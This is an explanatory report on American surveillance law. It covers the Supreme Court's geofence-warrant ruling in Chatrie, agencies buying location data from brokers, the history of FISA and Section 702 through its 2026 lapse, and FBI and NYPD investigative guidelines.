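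The warrant worked in three steps. Google first supplied anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour, which came to 19 users. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle. The police then chose three, and Google gave their names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

Justice Kagan held that the police had conducted a search. The records in *Carpenter* logged the suspect's location about 101 times a day and placed him within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile. Location History logs a user's location 720 times a day on average, and it placed Chatrie to within about 20 metres. Users also consult and edit the record, so Kagan compared it to a personal journal.

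The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that the amendment does not exempt short periods of surveillance, and that the agents had recorded Katz for only 18 minutes. Two hours are also more revealing when the police can pick them afterwards from a record of everywhere a person has been. She doubted that a grace period could work, because if six hours were exempt, an officer might be able to ask for the morning's data and then, half an hour later, for the afternoon's.

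The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on, as only about a third of Google's account holders had. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly urged users to do so, often warning that their devices would not otherwise "work correctly", and did not tell them how often it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including email, requires them to opt in to something, so little on a phone would remain protected if opting in forfeited protection.

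Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He would drop both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine and ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie. He thought it did, because Google's terms described the data as the user's information and let Chatrie edit or delete it.

Justice Alito, in dissent, thought the decision wrong and pointless. Courts admit evidence that officers gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant, even if the warrant turns out to be invalid, and most of the appeals judges had already applied this good-faith exception to Chatrie. Google had also moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025, so it could no longer answer such warrants. On the law, Alito stressed that the search area centred on a public place, that the data covered two hours and that the service was voluntary. He also asked why the police need a warrant for phone locations but not for bank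 records, which can show whether someone has paid a psychiatrist or donated to a church. The majority has no very good answer except that *Carpenter* drew the line there. Justice Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but would not have extended it to public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed. Justice Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent arguing that the Court should not have taken the case.

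The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step and whether the good-faith exception still applies. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought the second and third steps were plainly invalid because the police, not a judge, had decided whose movements to examine. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

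The Fourth Circuit had not ruled by early December 2026 but had scheduled argument for 9 December, according to Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026), a post by the law professor Orin Kerr. Kerr expects it to disagree with the Fifth Circuit, which held in 2024 that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional. Judges in the Fifth Circuit's territory, which includes Texas, now refuse to sign them. Police could therefore be able to get a geofence warrant in Virginia but not in Texas until the Supreme Court intervenes again. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find Chatrie's warrant too broad.

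Chatrie will probably gain nothing. Carpenter won in the Supreme Court but lost his appeal the next year because investigators had relied in good faith on the statute then in force. This good-faith exception makes new limits apply mostly to future cases, which is fair to the police but gives defendants less reason to spend years fighting for such limits.

### Buying location data

*Chatrie* requires a warrant when the police demand location records from a company. An agency can often buy similar records instead, which is the clearest current example of displacement.

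Suppose immigration officers want to know who crossed a remote stretch of the border last month. A weather app with permission to see a phone's location sends that location and a code identifying the phone to an advertising firm. A data broker buys feeds like this from thousands of apps and merges them. The officers subscribe to the broker's database, draw a box on a map and choose dates, and the software lists the phones that were there. They can then see where any one of those phones went before and after. The data contains no names, but the officers can usually identify a phone's owner from the house where it is at night and the workplace where it is on weekdays. The officers have followed the same three steps as Chatrie's warrant without going to a judge.

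The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had bought phone location data and used it in immigration enforcement. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. In 2023 Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought location data without first completing the privacy reviews that federal law requires.

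A gap in a 1986 statute lets government agencies buy customer records from data brokers. The statute stops phone and internet companies from volunteering these records to the government, but it lets them pass many of the records to private buyers, and it generally does not bind a broker who resells them. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether such purchases are constitutional. Agencies argue that buying data compels nobody and gets them only what any other customer could buy. *Chatrie* weakens that argument, since Kagan wrote that the police conduct a search when they "acquire that information", and she refused to treat opting in as giving up privacy. But in that case Google acted under a court order, whereas a broker sells willingly.

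In a criminal investigation, federal officers therefore face very different rules for information that may be equally revealing:

| Information | What officers need, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A live phone call | A Title III order |
| The numbers a phone dials | A court order, which the judge must grant if a government lawyer certifies relevance |
| Bank records | A subpoena or similar demand, often with notice to the customer |
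| Location records from a phone company or Google | A warrant, except in emergencies |
| Location data from a broker | A contract with the broker |

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have required agencies to get a court order for data that they now buy. The Biden administration opposed it and the Senate never voted on it. Montana passed its own restriction on state agencies in 2025, but in November 2026 federal law still allowed agencies to buy such data without a court order.

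### Courts or legislatures

Kerr has argued since *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004) that legislatures should take the lead while a technology is still changing. Judges see only the cases that reach them, often years after the events, and must rely on the facts the two sides supply. Legislators can hold hearings, write detailed rules before a dispute arises and revise them later. Alito's dissent in *Chatrie* likewise gives legislatures the primary responsibility. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in the same case, argued that the police had probably not conducted a search, since Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on.

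The dates support Kerr's complaint about courts. The Supreme Court took 39 years to overrule *Olmstead*. It ruled on Google's location data ten years after the first geofence warrant and 11 months after Google stopped storing the data centrally. Congress responded to *Miller* faster, within three years.

The law professor Daniel Solove replied in 2005 that statutes are no more complete or up to date than court rulings, and that their remedies are often weaker. Title III's rule on excluding evidence, for example, covers phone calls but not emails. Later events have mostly supported him. The 1986 statute allowed investigators to obtain many emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, which may have made sense when few people kept messages that long. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution required a warrant anyway. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to add that requirement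 to the statute, but the bill died in the Senate. The weaker standard that investigators used against Carpenter also dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and the Supreme Court, not Congress, replaced it.

Title III, the most detailed and longest-lived of these protections, required action by both the Supreme Court and Congress. Congress had failed for almost three decades to pass a wiretapping law, but it passed one within months after *Berger* and *Katz* made warrantless taps unconstitutional in criminal cases. Agencies that buy location data can now keep buying it for as long as Congress does nothing, just as the Justice Department could keep wiretapping before 1967.

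Another advantage of a constitutional ruling is that Congress cannot repeal it, although a later Court can overturn it. Only five justices, including Kagan, supported her reasoning in *Chatrie*. Courts do worse on the details. Seven years after the robbery in Midlothian, the police know that they need a warrant for this kind of data, but they still do not know what a valid one must contain.

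## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 to 2026

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 to govern surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, which *Keith* had left undecided. The act, which is still in force, requires a special court's approval for most wiretapping of suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. President George W. Bush secretly bypassed it after the attacks of 2001, and Congress later rewrote the act to allow much of what he had ordered. Section 702, a power added in that rewrite, expired in June 2026, but the agencies are still using it.

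### What the Church Committee found

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement at home. The Senate responded by setting up a committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, to investigate the intelligence agencies. Over the next 15 months it found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had kept a watch list of Americans, many of them opponents of the Vietnam War, and had searched international messages for their names. Documents declassified in 2013 showed that Church himself had been on the list. The FBI had mailed Martin Luther King recordings from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

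The committee blamed much of this on vague authority. Since Roosevelt's memorandum of 1940, officials had relied on phrases such as "subversive activities" and "national security", and nobody outside the executive branch had checked whether a target fitted them. The committee recommended that judges do this.

Hardly anyone was punished. Justice Department lawyers decided not to prosecute anyone for the NSA's interceptions. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI leaders of authorising illegal break-ins, and President Reagan pardoned both the next year.

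### How the 1978 act worked

Suppose that in 1980 FBI agents wanted to tap the home phone of an American engineer they suspected of passing designs to the Soviet Union. Under Roosevelt's system, they would have needed only the attorney general's signature. FISA required the attorney general to approve an application to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and a senior official to certify that its purpose was to gather foreign intelligence. A judge then had to find probable cause that the engineer was an agent of a foreign power and used that phone. For an American, being an agent generally meant doing secret work for a foreign power that involved, or might involve, a crime, so admiring the Soviet Union was not enough. The order lasted 90 days, and the agents had to follow minimisation procedures, which are rules for discarding irrelevant information about Americans.

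The chief justice chooses the court's members from sitting federal judges. They meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. A target normally learns of the tap only if prosecutors use the evidence, whereas Title III requires notice.

Congress also tried to prevent a repeat of what had happened to the 1934 ban. It made FISA and Title III the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance, and repealed the sentence in Title III that had disclaimed any limit on the president's power. An official who wiretapped without statutory authority could go to prison for up to five years. Even after Congress declared war, the president could authorise surveillance without a court order for only 15 days. The House had wanted a year, but negotiators for the two chambers settled on 15 days, which they considered enough time for Congress to decide whether the war required changes to the law.

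For two decades officials seem to have complied with the act, though most of the evidence comes from the government. The court had approved more than 10,000 applications by the end of 1999 and refused almost none. In 2000 the government admitted to the court that about 75 applications had contained errors, many of them in FBI agents' sworn statements.

The act covered calls taken from a wire inside the United States, but by design left out most interception abroad and most interception of satellite signals, unless the agency was deliberately targeting an American at home. In the 1990s international traffic moved from satellites to undersea cables, and foreigners began using American email services. An email between two people in Pakistan might be stored on a server in California, where the NSA could need a court order to collect it. The agencies reasonably complained about this, because Congress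 had not set out to protect foreigners abroad.

### The secret programme after 11 September

On 4 October 2001 Bush authorised the NSA to operate outside FISA. The agency began intercepting, without court orders, calls and emails that had one end abroad and a suspected link to terrorism. It also collected Americans' phone and internet metadata in bulk. Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days. The White House briefed a few congressional leaders and, from early 2002, the presiding judge of the FISA court, but not the other judges.

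John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, issued a legal opinion on 2 November, a month after the surveillance had begun. He acknowledged that the act was written as exclusive, but argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally restrict the president's power to defend the country. Under this theory, no statute on the subject could bind the president, however clearly Congress worded it.

Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office that issues such opinions in 2003, thought Yoo's work was badly flawed. He and a colleague, Patrick Philbin, concluded that they could not defend part of the programme, the bulk collection of internet metadata. In March 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the programme's renewal. On 10 March two White House officials went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Ashcroft refused and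 said that Comey was in charge. Bush renewed the programme the next day with his counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign, and Bush then agreed to changes.

The internet metadata collection stopped for only about four months. In July 2004 the FISA court's presiding judge approved it under a section of the act meant for logging the numbers a phone dials. The rest of the programme continued on a new theory from Goldsmith, that Congress had implicitly permitted wartime surveillance when it authorised military force in September 2001. That argument was narrower than Yoo's, because Congress could undo the permission. It was still hard to reconcile with the 15-day clause, which suspended the court's role for only 15 days after a declaration of war. An authorisation of force that did not mention wiretapping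 could hardly suspend it for years.

The administration could also easily have asked Congress for the power. Congress was rewriting parts of FISA that month and passed the Patriot Act on 25 October 2001. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said in 2005 that the administration had considered asking, but members of Congress had told it that the power would be hard to get. The Justice Department had reasoned the same way in 1954, when it preferred its own reading of the wiretapping ban to a bill with a warrant requirement.

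### Disclosure and legalisation

The New York Times had the story before the 2004 election but held it for more than a year at the White House's request. After the paper published it in December 2005, Bush confirmed the interception of international calls but not the bulk collection. Common Dreams reports that Judge Anna Diggs Taylor ruled in 2006 that the programme violated both FISA and the Constitution. An appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them, which was nearly impossible while the list of targets was secret.

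In January 2007 the administration moved the interception under the FISA court, but within months another judge on the court insisted on tighter conditions. Congress then passed the Protect America Act in August 2007, a temporary law that let the agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual orders. The FISA Amendments Act, which replaced it in July 2008, added Title VII to FISA, including Section 702, and gave phone companies immunity from the roughly 40 lawsuits over their part in the secret programme. Barack Obama, then a senator running for president, had promised to oppose immunity but voted for the act.

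The government prosecuted nobody for the surveillance. The FBI raided the home of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had tipped off the Times, but prosecutors never charged him. Congress passed an act that restated the exclusivity clause and protected the companies from lawsuits for helping to violate it. The act also required agencies to get a court order before targeting an American abroad, which FISA had not done.

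### Section 215 and the phone records

The bulk collection of phone records moved to another part of the act. Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the FISA court to order a business to produce "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted that every American's call records were relevant because terrorists' calls would be among them, a reading under which "relevant" excluded almost nothing. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act, later objected that Congress had never intended that reading.

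The NSA stored the records for five years. An analyst needed reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism to start a search from it, but could then follow the calls outwards for three steps. If each person had called 75 others, the third step alone would include about 422,000 people. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking incoming records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The judge tightened the rules but let the collection continue, and the public was not told.

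In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". That June the Guardian published a court order for Verizon's call records, the first of the documents Edward Snowden had copied. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, found no case in which the call records programme had changed the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme.

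Section 215 was due to expire weeks later. It lapsed for about a day and a half before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June 2015, which restored it without bulk collection. Under the new system, the phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of a suspect. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because companies had sent it data it had no right to receive, and it shut the system down early in 2019.

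Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and this time Congress did not revive it. The two chambers had passed different bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House abandoned the effort. FISA reverted to an older version that covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms, though the wider power survives for investigations that began before the lapse. Orders for business records still produced data on 268,369 identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in 2025, up from 63,260 in 2024, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. This is far less than a record of every American's calls, but it is a lot for a power whose main part expired five years earlier.

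Congress might have tried harder to keep Section 215 if the FBI had not just misused ordinary FISA orders. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email used in the application process and received probation. Many Republicans who had defended the intelligence agencies under Bush now distrusted them.

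### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702 the court approves a programme and leaves the choice of targets to the agencies. Congressional Research Service describes the legal steps, which look like this in practice:

1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification for the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. The approved subjects are counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, the international drug trade.
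2. The FISA court reviews the rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results. It can approve the certification for up to a year. It sees no list of targets.
3. An NSA analyst picks a target, such as a suspected arms dealer in Dubai, and identifies his email address. The analyst must reasonably believe that he is a foreigner outside the United States and likely to have relevant information. He need not be a suspect in any crime.
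4. The government sends the email provider a directive, and the provider hands over his messages. The NSA also collects some traffic from the cables that carry internet data.
5. The messages go into databases. If the dealer writes to a cousin in Chicago, the cousin's side of the correspondence goes in too. The agencies call this incidental collection.
6. An FBI agent who is interested in the cousin can search the FBI's share of the data for his name or email address and read what comes up, without a warrant.

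Most of the argument is about the sixth step. The agencies could not have targeted the cousin, but once they have his messages they can search for them deliberately. Critics call this a backdoor search. Defenders answer that the government obtained the messages lawfully and that police do not need a warrant to reread their own files. But police usually have those files because a judge approved collecting them or a particular investigation justified it, whereas no judge considered the cousin or the dealer.

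In a ruling made public in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall in Brooklyn held that FBI searches of this kind had violated the Fourth Amendment. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to Section 702 itself by five votes to four, because the lawyers and human rights groups who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their communications.

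### The case for the programme

The best-documented success came in 2009, when the NSA was monitoring an email address used by an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted a message from someone in the United States asking urgently about recipes for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway, and arrested him. A rule against incidental collection would have prevented the NSA from collecting the message, because it came from an American resident writing to a foreign target. Requiring a warrant for searches would not have blocked the discovery, since nobody needed to search for Zazi to find his message.

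The number of targets has kept growing, from 291,824 in 2024 to an estimated 349,823 in 2025. The government attributes more than 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing to information collected under Section 702, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The agencies' own fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, credits Section 702 with 77% of the FBI's technical reporting on Iran. These figures are good evidence that analysts rely on the programme, but they do not show how much of the intelligence comes from searches for information about Americans, which reformers want to restrict.

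Supporters also point to better compliance. Staff of the oversight board found that more than 99.8% of targeting decisions followed the rules and that the FBI's searches for Americans had fallen by about 87%, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). They also reported that the NSA had not resumed collecting messages that merely mention a target, which it stopped doing in 2017 after repeatedly breaking the court's rules on searching them.

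### Improper searches and the 2024 renewal

Justice Department reviewers found that FBI analysts had run more than 278,000 improper searches, and that the problem was worst in late 2020 and early 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The subjects included protesters from across the political spectrum, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). Critics often cite the total number of searches the FBI ran in 2021, up to 3.4 million, but that figure includes proper searches, and more than half of the total came from one investigation into Russian attempts to hack American infrastructure.

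Earlier reforms had done little to stop this. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal investigations. Five years later the FBI had never applied for one, although reviewers had found cases that required one.

When Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2024, Representative Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, proposed requiring a warrant for most searches for Americans' communications. The amendment failed on a 212 to 212 vote in the House. Both parties split, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats in favour. The American Conservative (2026) blames Speaker Mike Johnson, who had previously supported such a rule but voted against this one, although any other opponent could also have changed the result by voting for it. The House had passed similar restrictions in 2014 and 2015 as amendments to spending bills,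 but they never became law.

The resulting act, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, both limited and expanded surveillance. It banned most FBI searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Agents now needed a supervisor's or lawyer's approval to search for an American and had to record their reasons, and the Justice Department had to audit the searches. The FBI had already adopted most of these rules itself. The act also added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and widened the definition of companies that have to help. Civil liberties groups warned in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) that the new definition could reach landlords who provide internet connections to newsrooms and law firms. The oversight board's staff found that the government had so far used the definition narrowly.

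The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures are too low. In August 2024 Justice Department reviewers discovered that agents had been using a filtering tool to pick out Americans' communications, without approval and without counting its uses as searches. The FBI switched the tool off early in 2025. On 17 March 2026 the FISA court renewed the programme for a year but objected to other filtering tools, according to press reports of the ruling, which remains classified. The Brennan Center takes this to mean that the violations have continued and spread to the NSA and CIA.

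That may be right, but outsiders cannot check it without the ruling. The agencies may believe that narrowing down a set of results is not a new search. If so, they have reinterpreted the 2024 act less than two years after Congress passed it. The drop since 2022 is too large for a single tool to explain easily, and it began before the act. So the FBI's restraint is probably due partly to the scandals and its own rules, as well as to Congress.

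### The lapse of June 2026

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024 for only two years, after earlier renewals of five years or more, so it was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The White House wanted an extension without changes. Republican rebels defeated House bills to extend the power for five years and for 18 months, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year extension, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. The Senate declined to take up that bill and on 30 April passed a short extension to 12 June, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026).

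By early June negotiators from both parties had nearly agreed on a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. The director helps write the Section 702 certifications, and Democrats who had supported the deal refused to vote for it. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, with seven Republicans voting with the Democrats.

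On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 votes to 218. The bill needed a two-thirds majority under the fast procedure that Republican leaders had chosen. The Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026) reported that 19 Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted in favour. Section 702 expired the next day for the first time.

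All of Title VII was repealed automatically, under a clause that Congress wrote in 2008 and repeatedly postponed. But a transition clause in the same act keeps "any order, authorization, or directive" in effect until its own expiry date. Because the FISA court approved the current certifications on 17 March, collection can lawfully continue until March 2027. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) explains that companies still risk fines of $250,000 a day if they refuse a directive and are still immune from lawsuits if they obey. The court settled a similar dispute in 2008, when it ordered Yahoo to obey a directive issued under the Protect America Act even though the act had since expired.

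Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could remove with a vote. His concern was that a company might stop cooperating while it challenged the law. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replied that the court must decide such challenges within 30 days and would probably act faster.

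### The attempt to renew it through the defence bill

Supporters of Section 702 had reason to hurry after the Democrats won the November midterm elections. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed renewing it before the new members arrive in January by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. His strongest ally may be Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who is in line to chair it. Himes urged colleagues to "take the win that's on the table". *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that he told The Hill the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

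Wyden sees the same forecast as a reason to wait. Sledge (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that Wyden had told The Intercept he had never felt so close to real reform. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. The civil society groups that want the data broker loophole closed replied that adding the renewal to a defence bill at the last stage would prevent a proper debate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, still treated the outcome as open.

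### Did the sunset clause limit surveillance?

By early December 2026, Section 702's expiry date had not stopped collection for even a day. The executive can extend collection by most of a year by getting the court to approve a new certification shortly before the deadline. The court approved one in March 2026, five weeks before the original expiry date in April, which moved the effective deadline to March 2027. The Biden administration had also sought another year from the court before the 2024 deadline, a move that Senator Ron Wyden called "utterly ridiculous" in a statement.

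This delay allows Congress to reject a bad bill without immediately cutting off intelligence, and Senator Dick Durbin relied on it in June when he argued that there was time to get the law right. But it also weakens the threat that makes a sunset useful to reformers, because the agencies lose nothing for months.

The clause has worked better as a source of bargaining points. Without an expiry date, Congress would have had little reason to vote on Section 702 in 2024 or 2026. But both sides bargain, and the 2024 deadline led to both the FBI's approval rules and a wider definition of the companies that must help with surveillance. Himes's hurry to act before January is the best evidence that expiry gives reformers leverage, because he would not need to meet that date if the power were permanent.

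Section 215 did end in practice, at least in its broad form. But by 2020 an appeals court had ruled against bulk collection, Congress had banned it, and the NSA had abandoned the program that replaced it. The sunset removed a power that few officials would still defend. Section 702 is different because the agencies depend on it, and it lapsed because of a dispute over an appointment, not because a majority wanted to end it.

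The automatic repeal also removed a privacy protection, the 2008 rule in Title VII that agencies need a court order to target Americans abroad. Once existing orders run out, those Americans will be protected mainly by an executive rule that requires the attorney general's approval, unless Congress restores the statute.

If Congress has still not acted by 17 March 2027, the agencies will have to seek individual orders under the original 1978 procedure to keep collecting from American companies. They cannot do that for 350,000 targets, many of whom would not meet the probable cause standard anyway. Some of the collection could move overseas, where FISA mostly does not apply. On 6 June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.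 If such an order covered wiretapping inside the United States, it would probably conflict with the exclusivity clause, which Congress did not repeal, and the president's lawyers would need an argument much like Yoo's.

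## American limits set by executive order, guidelines and oversight boards

The executive order that Cotton and Grassley asked for would expand surveillance, but presidents and attorneys general also write rules that restrict it. These rules matter most where Congress and the courts have not set limits. For example, the Fourth Amendment does not stop an FBI agent from taking notes at a public meeting. Since 1976, the limits on that kind of surveillance have come mainly from the attorney general, who can also change them.

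### The FBI's guidelines

Edward Levi promised at his confirmation hearings in 1975 to write rules for the FBI, and his guidelines on domestic security investigations took effect in April 1976. According to EPIC's *The Attorney General's Guidelines*, Levi barred the bureau from investigating speech that did not advocate violence, disrupting lawful political activity, or trying to discredit people as it had tried to discredit Martin Luther King. Agents needed "specific and articulable facts" pointing to crime before they could open a full investigation. With only an allegation that a group was planning violence, they could make a preliminary inquiry, normally for up to 90 days.

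The FBI had more than 21,000 open domestic security investigations in mid-1973, under 5,000 in early 1976 and 626 in September 1976. Most of the drop came before the guidelines, while Congress was investigating the bureau, and the rest came soon after.

Levi invited Congress and the public to comment on his draft guidelines, except those for foreign intelligence, which stayed secret. But the guidelines were still "purely Attorney General documents", as the Justice Department official Hank Habicht later wrote in a memo to an attorney general. In 1979 the Carter administration backed a bill to put the FBI's rules into a statute. Congress never passed it, so any later attorney general could rewrite the guidelines.

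Attorney General William French Smith revised Levi's rules in 1983, under President Reagan, after Senate hearings on whether they had hampered the FBI. Agents could now investigate when facts "reasonably indicate" that two or more people are pursuing political goals through violence and crime. The revision followed a change of government, without an attack like that of 2001.

Some surveillance had also moved outside the domestic rules. From 1983 to 1985 the FBI investigated the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador, an American group that opposed Reagan's policy in Central America. The bureau classed the case as international terrorism, which put it under the secret foreign intelligence guidelines. The FBI found no crime to prosecute. The public learned the extent of the investigation in 1988 through a freedom of information request, and the FBI then disciplined six employees.

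Attorney General John Ashcroft issued the next major revision in May 2002, eight months after the September 11 attacks. It let agents visit any place or event open to the public to detect or prevent terrorism, even without a lead about anyone there. They could keep only information related to possible crime or terrorism. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in *Analysis of Changes to Attorney General Guidelines* (Johnson 2002) that the old rules had not hampered the FBI before the attacks, and that poor analysis better explained the failure to stop them.

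Michael Mukasey's 2008 guidelines created a new category of investigation, the assessment. To open one, an agent needs an authorised purpose, such as preventing terrorism, but does not need facts suggesting the target has done anything wrong. During an assessment, agents can follow people and use informants. Agents may not investigate solely to monitor lawful speech, but they can satisfy that rule by naming a second purpose.

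| Guidelines | To start a low-level inquiry | To open a full domestic security investigation | To attend a public meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levi, 1976 | An allegation or other information about political violence and federal crime | "Specific and articulable facts" | No express rule, but agents generally needed a lead or an open inquiry |
| Smith, 1983 | Information that called for further scrutiny | Facts that "reasonably indicate" a violent criminal enterprise | No express rule, but agents generally needed a lead or an open inquiry |
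| Ashcroft, 2002 | Information that called for further scrutiny | Facts that "reasonably indicate" a violent criminal enterprise | A counterterrorism purpose |
| Mukasey, 2008 | An authorised purpose | Facts that reasonably indicate a crime or security threat | An authorised purpose |

The test for opening a full investigation has changed little since 1983. The main change was at lower levels of inquiry, where agents gained ways to gather information before they had any particular reason to suspect someone.

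In *Attorney General Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, Caproni (2008), the FBI's general counsel, defended the new rules to senators as clearer, more uniform and part of the bureau's transformation into a domestic intelligence agency. Under the older rules, an agent checking a tip could sometimes follow a suspected drug dealer but not a suspected terrorist, because criminal and national security cases fell under different guidelines. But Mukasey could have removed that inconsistency without dropping the requirement for facts about the target. In the first four months under his rules, the FBI opened 11,667 assessments of people and groups, of which 427 led to more intensive investigations. Some of the rest were presumably sensible checks on tips that came to nothing, so the ratio does not show how many were unjustified.

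Internal rules also depend on the agency's willingness to follow them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005) found violations in 87% of the informant files it examined. In another review, the inspector general examined an FBI agent's visit to an antiwar leafleting event in Pittsburgh in November 2002. A supervisor had sent the agent, who was new, to look for terrorism suspects there. The supervisor had no real reason to expect any and mainly wanted to give him something to do on a slow day. The FBI later gave Congress a false account of the visit.

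All three major revisions since 1976 had loosened Levi's rules. When the presidency changed parties in 2009, President Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, kept the latest revision, Mukasey's guidelines.

### The Handschu settlement in New York

New York's police also loosened similar rules after the same attacks, but they needed a judge's permission. Barbara Handschu and other activists had sued the New York Police Department in 1971 over its surveillance of political groups. A federal court approved a settlement in 1985, and an appeals court upheld it in 1986, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Handschu v. Special Services Division*.

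Under the 1985 terms, the police needed specific information about a committed or threatened crime before they could investigate political activity. Only one unit could run such investigations. It answered to the Handschu Authority, a panel of two senior police officials and a civilian whom the mayor appointed. The unit needed the panel's approval to send an undercover officer into a group.

In September 2002 the department asked the court to change the settlement. It argued that terrorists plan in secret, so officers who had to wait for specific information about a crime might wait too long. Judge Charles Haight agreed in 2003 and allowed new rules modelled on Ashcroft's guidelines. The new rules no longer required the panel's advance approval. Within a year of the attorney general's revision for the FBI, a court settlement that was supposed to be harder to change had been revised along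 the same lines.

After learning that officers had questioned arrested antiwar protesters about their politics, Haight soon made the new guidelines part of his court order so that the plaintiffs could ask him to hold the city in contempt for violations. Even so, the police catalogued Muslim-owned cafes and shops and sent informants into mosques. The Associated Press, not the court, exposed this in 2011.

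The old lawsuit then allowed its lawyers to question police officials under oath. In 2012 the head of police intelligence, Thomas Galati, testified that reports from the unit that mapped Muslim neighbourhoods had not produced a lead during his time in charge. The lawyers asked Haight to enforce the guidelines, and a group of Muslim New Yorkers filed a second suit, *Raza v. City of New York*. Bill de Blasio, who became mayor in 2014, closed the mapping unit and, in January 2016, settled both cases.

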